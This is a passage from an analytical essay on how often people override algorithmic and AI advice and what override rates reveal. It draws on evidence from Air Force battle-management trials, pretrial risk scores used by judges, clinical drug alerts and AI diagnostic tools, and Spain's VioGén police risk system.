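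The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as humans and that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. That fault must therefore have caused at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. Crews could have rejected all of these if they spotted the pattern, but might otherwise have approved them repeatedly.

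An ordinary override rate would mean little in this setting. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew that picked one solution per problem would have "rejected" over 99% of them without finding fault with any.

In the third trial, that September, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made themselves, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison favours the machine because the organisers deliberately put crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, and the winning company had carefully reformatted the briefing data for its software (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The colonel in charge said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational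 use.

Even so, the gap raises doubt about whether people who produce workable plans only half the time can recognise the 3% of the best tool's plans that won't work. Perhaps they can, since finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than inventing a good one. One participating lieutenant described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions", which suggests that she could see what they lacked. But the published results don't give the number of bad plans that crews caught, so the crews might have stopped all of them or none.

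The Air Force's later announcements don't report how often crews caught a bad plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reported faster decisions in a larger trial in May 2026 and said that the analysis was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes software that gave crews and companies measurements from each trial as they worked. The Air Force may therefore already have the records needed to calculate that rate.

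## Are judges right when they overrule a risk score?

Courts keep records of thousands of real decisions, which sometimes include what happened after a judge ignored the advice, though courts can't plant errors in that advice as experimenters do. Judges often ignore it, whereas prison and police staff seldom disagree with their own risk tools, so researchers can use court records to check whether people who frequently overrule a machine make better judgments than it does. Most of the judges they have studied did not, at least in predicting what defendants would do.

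### What the score predicts and how a judge departs from it

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release him, with or without conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The hearing typically takes two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

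Most of these scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). Kentucky's older tool added points for factors such as a missed court date or a pending case. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

A risk score becomes advice only when someone attaches a recommendation to it. Kentucky's legislature did this in June 2011, when a new law recommended that judges not demand money for the release of anyone rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A court officer read the risk level to the judge over the phone, and a judge who wanted to demand money anyway had to give a reason, though "flight risk" was enough. That reason reveals little, because the score had already estimated the risk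 that the defendant wouldn't turn up in court.

Researchers also count overrides differently. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a randomised trial in Utah, counts a defendant as released if the judge required no cash bail, even if the defendant stayed in jail because of another case. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) counts a defendant as released if he got out of jail. Under this second definition, a judge who sets bail has followed a recommendation to release if the defendant can pay, and has overridden it if he can't.

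### Kentucky's judges overrode the advice and still responded to it

Albright analysed about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The new law recommended release without money bail in 90% of them, although judges had previously granted it in 32%. In an earlier version of the study, Albright estimated that the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released this way by 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%. Judges therefore overrode roughly 54% of the recommendations for these defendants.

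The law changed about 15 decisions in every 100, even though judges overrode its recommendations 54% of the time. Before the law existed, their decisions had departed from what it would recommend 69% of the time. The override rate alone doesn't show this change, and could make it look as if the judges paid no attention to the recommendations.

The same judges using the same score would also have had a much lower override rate if the legislature had set a lower cutoff. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of scores below 14. According to estimates in the earlier version, judges overrode about 25% of the recommendations for defendants with a score of 0 and about 72% for those with a score of 13.

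Albright thinks judges followed the new advice partly because it protected them from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can say that the legislature recommended releasing him. The best evidence for this comes from people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. The score gave judges no new information about them, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this may explain some of the overall increase. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

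The effect faded. The Intercept (2020) reports on Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which found an initial 13-point rise in release without money bail. More than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. The effect on who got out of jail was smaller still. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but it rose by four. (Some defendants would have paid their bail and got out anyway.)

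*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes some judges who don't engage with the score at all. Such a judge will still depart from it whenever her own view differs, so she may have a high override rate without ever having considered the advice. Frequent overrides show that a judge isn't approving everything, but they don't show that she considered the recommendation and decided it was wrong.

### Why nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done

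It is harder to tell whether the overrides were good decisions, and a single case rarely shows this. If a score puts a defendant's chance of missing court at one in ten and he misses it, the recommendation to release him may still have been sensible. Researchers therefore have to compare large groups of defendants, and they have no outcome data for many of them.

Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 80 of them and jails the other 20. Of the 80, eight (10%) miss court or are arrested again. The 20 in jail can't do either, so nobody finds out whether she was right to jail them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for some decisions.

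| How many of the 20 would have misbehaved | Share | How good her overrides were |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | She spotted dangers that the score missed |
| 2 | 10% | No better than jailing 20 people at random |
| 0 | 0% | Worse than random, because she jailed the safest people |

The court's records would be identical in all three cases. The score recommended release for both the 20 and the 80, but the judge may have jailed the 20 because of something it left out, such as a threat against a witness. The researchers therefore can't assume that the 20 would have behaved like the 80 without presupposing an answer to the question they are studying, which is whether she was right to jail them.

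It is also harder to detect a judge's mistake when she jails a defendant the score recommended releasing than when she releases one it recommended jailing, because no one can see what the jailed defendant would have done if released. Similarly, a headquarters may never learn whether a target it rejected was real.

When cases are assigned to judges at random, it is possible to estimate how many jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. Suppose a more lenient judge is randomly assigned another 100 defendants from the same pool. He releases all of them, and 20 misbehave. The two groups should differ only by chance, so about 20 of the strict judge's defendants would also have misbehaved if she had released everyone. Eight of those were among the 80 she released, which leaves about 12 among the 20 she jailed. Her overrides were therefore much better than chance. If only ten of the lenient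 judge's defendants had misbehaved, the estimate for those she jailed would be two, and her overrides would have been no better than chance.

With only 100 cases each, luck could easily turn 20 into 15 or 25, so real studies need thousands of cases. Few judges release everyone, so researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against his or her release rate, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The resulting estimate is reliable only if the trend continues along the same line.

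### Most judges did worse than the score

Angelova and colleagues used this method in a large mid-Atlantic city where the schedule assigned judges to cases more or less at random. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper, and the journal version reports the same main results.

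Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the risk score at the same release rate to separate her leniency from her skill at prediction. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score. That estimate depended on random assignment, without which the same records could only place the share between 0% and 98%.

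The study's most surprising claim is that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This claim is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on comparing the 15.9% of released defendants who misbehaved with the estimated 14.7% of all defendants who would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved. A different extrapolation lowers the 14.7% to 13.5%, which implies a rate of about 2% among those jailed. That is hard to believe, because people with long records are overrepresented in that group.

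Cash bail is a plausible reason why judges might jail the wrong people. It makes release depend partly on wealth, so a low-risk defendant who is poor may stay in jail while a riskier one pays and leaves. The judges who did worse than the score set cash bail more often, and did especially badly when they used it.

Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released. But the number of defendants who are released and then misbehave would rise from about 13 to about 15 in every 100, because more people would be free.

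Judges who override risk scores more often do not appear to prevent more crime. In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who usually followed a score with judges who seldom did. The judges who usually followed it released more than three times as many people, but defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. This comparison largely avoids the selective labels problem because it includes all defendants assigned to a judge, whether or not they were jailed. It is valid only if the two groups of judges received similar cases.

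Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found that judges in a large county in the southeastern United States often replaced the risk tool's advice with something harsher, frequently a requirement to pay money.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the score. Simply ranking all 62 would have put some at the top by luck, so Angelova and colleagues adjusted for chance. They then split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half to check whether performance lasted. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher than the score's, the rate in the later cases was about 0.7 points higher on average. Judges therefore seem to differ in skill, although the data are too noisy to grade most of them reliably as individuals.

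Their "high-skill" group should be read with some caution for the same reason. It includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the score was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify. As a group, though, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the score's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The two groups overrode the score about equally often, at similar risk levels, and for defendants who looked similar in the data that the score used. A court therefore could not identify its best judges by looking for either high or low override rates.

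The better judges differed from the rest in how they used information that the score ignored. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the score's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so the other information they considered was helping, while the remaining judges did worse than the model of theirs.

The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to news. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and defendants'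 finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

Experience, political party and having a law degree didn't predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, treats the findings about better judges as suggestive because they come from only 62 judges.

### A trial with a different result

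In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues report a Wisconsin trial that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA score in each case. They believe it was the first such trial in a working court. In their early results, seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

*Man and machine* reports that judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, which implies an override rate of about 30%. But if the score changed few decisions, judges would have made many of the decisions in that 70% without it.

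*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. The PSA's advice didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge.

This result and the mid-Atlantic study's don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the score ranked defendants, with the number of people released set to match each judge's. The Wisconsin analysis tested the recommendations as written, including the designers' choice of when to recommend cash bail. A score can rank people well and still come with recommendations that are too harsh. A judge would be right to override those recommendations even if she couldn't have ranked the defendants better herself.

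### When a departure isn't an error

All of these comparisons evaluate judges by how well they predict misconduct, but judges may care about other things too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists several reasons to let judges depart from a score: the data may contain errors, the case may be unusual, the judge may know something morally important that the score leaves out, or people may see a human decision about an individual as more legitimate. Outcome data can test the first two reasons, because a wrong record or an unusual case should make the score less accurate, but rearrest rates can't show whether a decision was legitimate.

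The best support for the objection comes from Virginia, where courts used a risk score for reoffending to advise judges on felony sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways that were "suggestive of alternative objectives". The score led to no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

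In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The main effect would have been to imprison more people under 23, so the judges had evidently been sparing young offenders whom the tool rated as risky. A judge who sends a 19-year-old home may accept that he is likely to reoffend but think his age makes him less to blame, in which case her override isn't a failed prediction. Similarly, the officers in Gaza who called off strikes because families were at home weren't disputing who the target was.

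The objection is weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges were focusing on the most serious misconduct. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the score. At least 74% did worse in every group the study examined, whether defendants were grouped by race, age, education or severity of the charge. These checks can't cover every aim, such as keeping a parent at home with her children, but a judge there who pursued that aim would be exceeding the legal mandate.

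"Other aims" could also be used to excuse any override. One safeguard is to ask whether a judge's overrides fit an aim she would be willing to state. Leniency towards the young fits such an aim, but jailing more people because a stranger committed a crime last night doesn't, and nor does changing policy at election time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Their override rate fell for a few weeks, but misconduct barely changed, so there was no sign that they were using the score more effectively.

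*Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's judges, found that their use of the score varied greatly and that they disagreed about whether to use it at all, which also suggests that they weren't applying a shared principle when they departed from it. A judge who rejects a score may just be replacing its rule with a cruder one of her own, rather than considering the individual closely. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites research by Dhami and Ayton showing that a simple decision tree with a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK.

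### Do judges depart more often for some races?

Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, according to slides by Albright. The abstract of the 2025 paper no longer mentions this result. *Ghosting the Machine* cites research that found the same pattern and concluded that the tool had widened racial gaps in release. Two people with the same score can face different charges, so the gap doesn't measure prejudice alone. Still, a recommendation meant to reduce detention helped white defendants more.

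The RAND report supports the same conclusion, since racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the score more often. The evidence from Virginia is mixed. *Ghosting the Machine* notes that judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, but Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggested that full compliance with the score would have slightly increased racial disparities. Both can be true if the score rates Black defendants as riskier on average.

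An overall override rate hides differences in how judges treat Black and white defendants. If judges overrode 60% of lenient recommendations for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants, the court could publish a single figure in between that wouldn't show the gap.

In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the score did among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. The judges who predicted better than the score also tended to treat defendants more equally, so pursuing racial fairness doesn't explain the less accurate judges' extra errors.

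## What do doctors' overrides of alerts and AI advice show?

When a doctor overrides a computer's drug warning, a reviewer can usually check the patient's chart later to see whether the warning applied, whereas nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers have checked thousands of overrides against patients' charts, so they can estimate how many were good decisions.

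### Doctors override most drug warnings

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record. It may show an alert if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy, kidneys too weak for the dose, or another prescription that interacts badly with the new one. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert and go ahead.

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts (*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*). Many later rates are near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support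 medication-related alerts* (2022) found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, often without recording a reason. The software there produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient.

Narrower alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 882 of 2,361 cases, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and only 4% of the rest, so they don't seem to have been dismissing the alert out of habit. These rates don't show whether past use made the drug safe.

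An override doesn't always mean that the doctor disagreed with the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

### Alert fatigue and bad alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the occasional alert that could have prevented harm. Such a clinician rejects advice whether or not it is right, much as a rubber-stamping commander accepts it.

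A careful doctor and a fatigued doctor can have the same override rate. Suppose the software shows 1,000 alerts and only 100 of them matter. The careful doctor overrides the 900 useless ones and heeds the other 100. The fatigued doctor also overrides 90% of the alerts, but she does so whether or not they matter, so she heeds only ten of the 100 that do.

Most real alerts can be irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022), reviewers examined 382 alerts from an emergency department, including 182 that doctors had not overridden, and judged only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Doctors therefore accepted at least 154 alerts that the reviewers considered irrelevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general were probably relevant more often. Still, doctors can override many alerts and also defer to the software too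 often.

### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) used a typical method in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. They sampled 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, wrote criteria for an acceptable override, and had reviewers apply the criteria to each patient's chart. A third reviewer settled disagreements. In such studies, an override might be acceptable because the patient has already taken the drug without trouble or because the doctor will monitor the patient.

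Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of overrides appropriate. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 95% of the time, they exceed chance by 27 of a possible 32 percentage points, so kappa is 0.84. Cho and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.93. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found kappas from 0.79 to 0.97.

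A high kappa shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons doctors gave, and it justifies an override only if someone then monitors the patient. The share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers called appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies, so a figure from one hospital is weak evidence about another with different alerts or criteria.

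### Similar override rates, very different decisions

Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts shown to doctors treating outpatients, in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but the quality of those overrides was completely different. Here are the figures that Poly and colleagues give for the study, converted to counts per 1,000 alerts:

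| | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 774 | 780 |
| Share of overrides judged appropriate | 92% | 12% |
| Appropriate overrides | 712 | 94 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 62 | 686 |

Doctors overrode the two kinds of alert at similar rates, 77% and 78%, but they wrongly overrode 11 times as many kidney alerts as allergy alerts. If a hospital published only the override rates, its doctors would look equally sceptical of both kinds.

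An override rate can also rise because the software got worse. Wong and colleagues, whose study Poly and colleagues include, looked at intensive care patients at a Boston hospital before and after it replaced its own alert system with a commercial one. Under the old system, clinicians overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 27% of those overrides appropriate. Under the new system, clinicians overrode 97%, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. The new software warned about electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had left out, and most of those warnings didn't matter.

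If the reviewed cases were typical, the share of kidney alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode fell from about 54% to 12%, even though the override rate rose. But the hospital's alerts of all kinds became roughly five times as common after the switch, so the number of wrongly overridden alerts may not have fallen, and patients weren't necessarily safer.

Doctors who override alerts unusually often can be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) picked the 62 primary-care clinicians with the highest override rates for drug interaction alerts and reviewed eight overrides from each. Reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure.

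Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for patient harm, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. In the Boston hospital's newer system, Wong and colleagues found possible or definite harm after 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones.

That sixfold gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 56 harmful events, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. Many involved a heart-rhythm measurement that was too high after the patient took the drug. The reviewers had used a reading of the same measurement from before the drug to help decide whether the override was appropriate. Patients whose readings were already high would therefore be more likely to be counted both as having had an inappropriate override and as having been harmed, even if the drug had no effect.

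### When AI misreads an image

A drug alert appears after the doctor has made a decision, while AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses can shape the decision, which is closer to what a targeting aid does.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

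With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%, so even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice making radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone.

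The advice in a recent lung-cancer trial was much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. Across 5,264 assisted readings, the AI was wrong in only 120. The trial's totals also make it possible to work out what happened when it was right:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 120 | 5,144 |
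| Pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's | 93 | 4,778 |
| Pathologist's final diagnosis differed | 27 | 366 |
| Override rate | 22.5% | 7.1% |

The pathologists caught under a quarter of the AI's errors. But in 81 of the 93 cases where they ended up with the AI's wrong answer, their unassisted diagnosis had been wrong too. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only the other 12. As with the West Point cadets, a log of only their final decisions would make the AI's influence look far more harmful than it was.

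The bigger problem was that pathologists were still wrong in 366 readings where the AI was right. About 93% of the pathologists' overrides were mistakes. Pathologists were right 83% of the time without AI and 91% with it, but the AI alone was right almost 98% of the time.

Bad advice sometimes changes more judgments than good advice does. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 38 times from right to wrong. The study reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%. Like the cadets' 3.9%, that is a share of all assessments, so it understates how often people followed bad advice when they received it.

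Time pressure did not change that 7%, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. This is mildly reassuring about commanders in a hurry, but the researchers had discarded too much data to test the results statistically.

### When a language model gives bad medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

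The group with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning and was about 18 points less likely to name the correct diagnosis as its first choice. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three in which they appeared, the second difference was about 37 points in those three.

The course didn't make the doctors immune, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

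In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the common suggestion that showing people the sources behind an AI's answer prevents blind trust. They built a system that answered dermatology questions with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then gave a final answer.

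Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their correct answer 65% of the time. Those who thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only eight of 23 for those who thought at least one did.

These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations, so a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the source more generously. Even so, adding evidence to a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it when it is wrong. A targeting screen that attaches an intelligence report to each target could have the same effect if the report looks relevant but doesn't establish who is in the building.

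Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 61 cases they did not adopt the system's correct answer when their own was wrong, and in 17 they gave up a correct answer when the system was wrong. The counts imply that the system was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better on average by accepting all of its advice.

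Whether AI advice helps doctors also depends on what they already know. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of that improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

### What clinicians do with AI advice at work

Experiments can exaggerate how often people see errors, so evidence from clinics that use AI daily is useful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o. In 62% of the visits, the clinicians changed nothing in response.

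The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians fully or partly acted on it in 67 (58%). They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. These figures are alarming on their face, because clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice more often than beneficial advice.

More likely, the two figures measure different things. Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious cases and found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes or failed to point one out. A clinician could "follow" that advice without changing her plan, but she usually had to change it to follow beneficial advice. The 58% therefore probably includes many errors that clinicians would have made anyway. Follow-up found no harm to patients from the bad advice.

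The same team then ran a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). In this version the software checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert when it found a critical problem. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%.

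The override rate is 23% if only outright rejections count, and about 80% (805 of 1,000 cases) if partial compliance also counts, since it modifies the recommendation. The panel thought that clinicians' decisions were justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were departures from the advice, at least 521 of the 805 departures were unjustified in the panel's view.

Yet treatment failure rates in the trial did not differ significantly, at 2.2% for patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% for the others. Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and the trial was only large enough to detect a big effect. Patients' outcomes alone would have given little sign that so many of the decisions were poor.

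*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women in German breast screening whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI software. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, the software displayed a prompt to look again. Radiologists saw this prompt 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and the accepted prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

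They rejected the other 1,156 prompts, an override rate of 52%. The study doesn't report how many of those women had cancer. A woman who isn't recalled for tests usually gets no biopsy, so some wrong rejections may go undetected for years, much as judges' wrong rejections do.

Mistakes in the other direction were easier to find. Doctors held conferences on 8,032 examinations that the AI had labelled normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for about every 400 cases discussed, which might still be worthwhile given the harm a missed cancer can do. But not all 8,032 were overrides, because often only one of the two radiologists used the AI software, and the one who raised the concern may never have seen the label.

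### How far the medical evidence applies to commanders

The kidney and allergy alerts are a good argument for judging a commander's overrides case by case. Independent officers could apply written criteria to a sample of her decisions, as the hospital reviewers did, but they would have to review her approvals too. Most of the drug-alert studies examined only overrides, because the main worry was that doctors would ignore good warnings. The main worry about a commander is that she will approve bad targets, and a study of overrides alone would miss all of those approvals.

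The high override rates for drug alerts also don't suggest that commanders will readily refuse targets a machine recommends. A doctor who overrides an alert continues with her own plan, while a commander who overrides a recommendation stops a plan someone else prepared. US commanders did something closer to overriding a drug alert when they bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence before the Minab strike. If those warnings appeared on most Iranian targets, officers may have learned to ignore them as doctors ignore allergy alerts.

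Reviewers of military decisions also have less evidence than reviewers of medical ones. A hospital can check a patient's earlier prescriptions, repeat a blood test, take a biopsy or phone the patient two weeks later. After a strike, the best evidence of who was in a building may be under the rubble, and the attacking force may have no access to the site.

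## What does it mean when officials or software users almost never refuse?

Doctors dismiss most drug warnings, but Spanish police and Catalan prison staff reportedly accept about 95% of the risk ratings from their software. The ratings may be good, or the officials may have stopped checking them, and we can't tell which from the published figures. A child-welfare office in Pennsylvania provides better evidence, because a software fault there gave staff wrong scores that researchers could later correct.

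### Spanish police and VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in an online form with her. The interior ministry's software, VioGén, uses the answers to rate the risk of another assault as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating determines her protection, which ranges from an occasional discreet check to a guard on her home.

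AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites the same study, but at one point says that 95% of *officers* left the rating alone, which is a different claim. If 5% of ratings are changed, it could be that every officer changes one rating in 20, or that one officer in 20 changes every rating they handle and the rest change none.

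The figure is also old. The ministry has changed its protocol three times since the 2014 study, in 2016, 2019 and 2025. The latest version took effect on 30 June 2025 with a new platform, VioGén-2, according to the ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) still gives an override rate of about 5%, but takes it from Eticas. Officials did repeat the 95% to the New York Times, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's report.

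Eticas reports that officers can raise a rating but can't lower it, so the override rate leaves out cases where they think a rating is too high. If an officer thought that 50 of 1,000 ratings were too low and 100 were too high, she could change only the 50. Her override rate would be 5%, although she disagreed with 15% of the ratings.

This restriction matters because officers cannot correct an exaggerated rating, and VioGén seems to be least reliable at the top of the scale. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, Martínez Garay (2025) found that it identifies low-risk cases well, but that many high or extreme ratings are not followed by another assault. Police protection probably prevented some assaults, and the designers accept false alarms to avoid leaving women unprotected.

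Disagreeing also takes officers more time, because they have to write an extra report to justify it. Martínez Cristóbal adds that officers fear personal blame if they contradict the software and someone gets hurt. That argument is less convincing here, since an officer who raises a rating gives the woman more protection. Workload is a likelier deterrent. Eticas cites observations that officers relied more on the automatic rating as the Covid-19 pandemic increased their work. If the cases hadn't changed, this increased reliance would be better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 95% figure, because being busy doesn't make the software more accurate.

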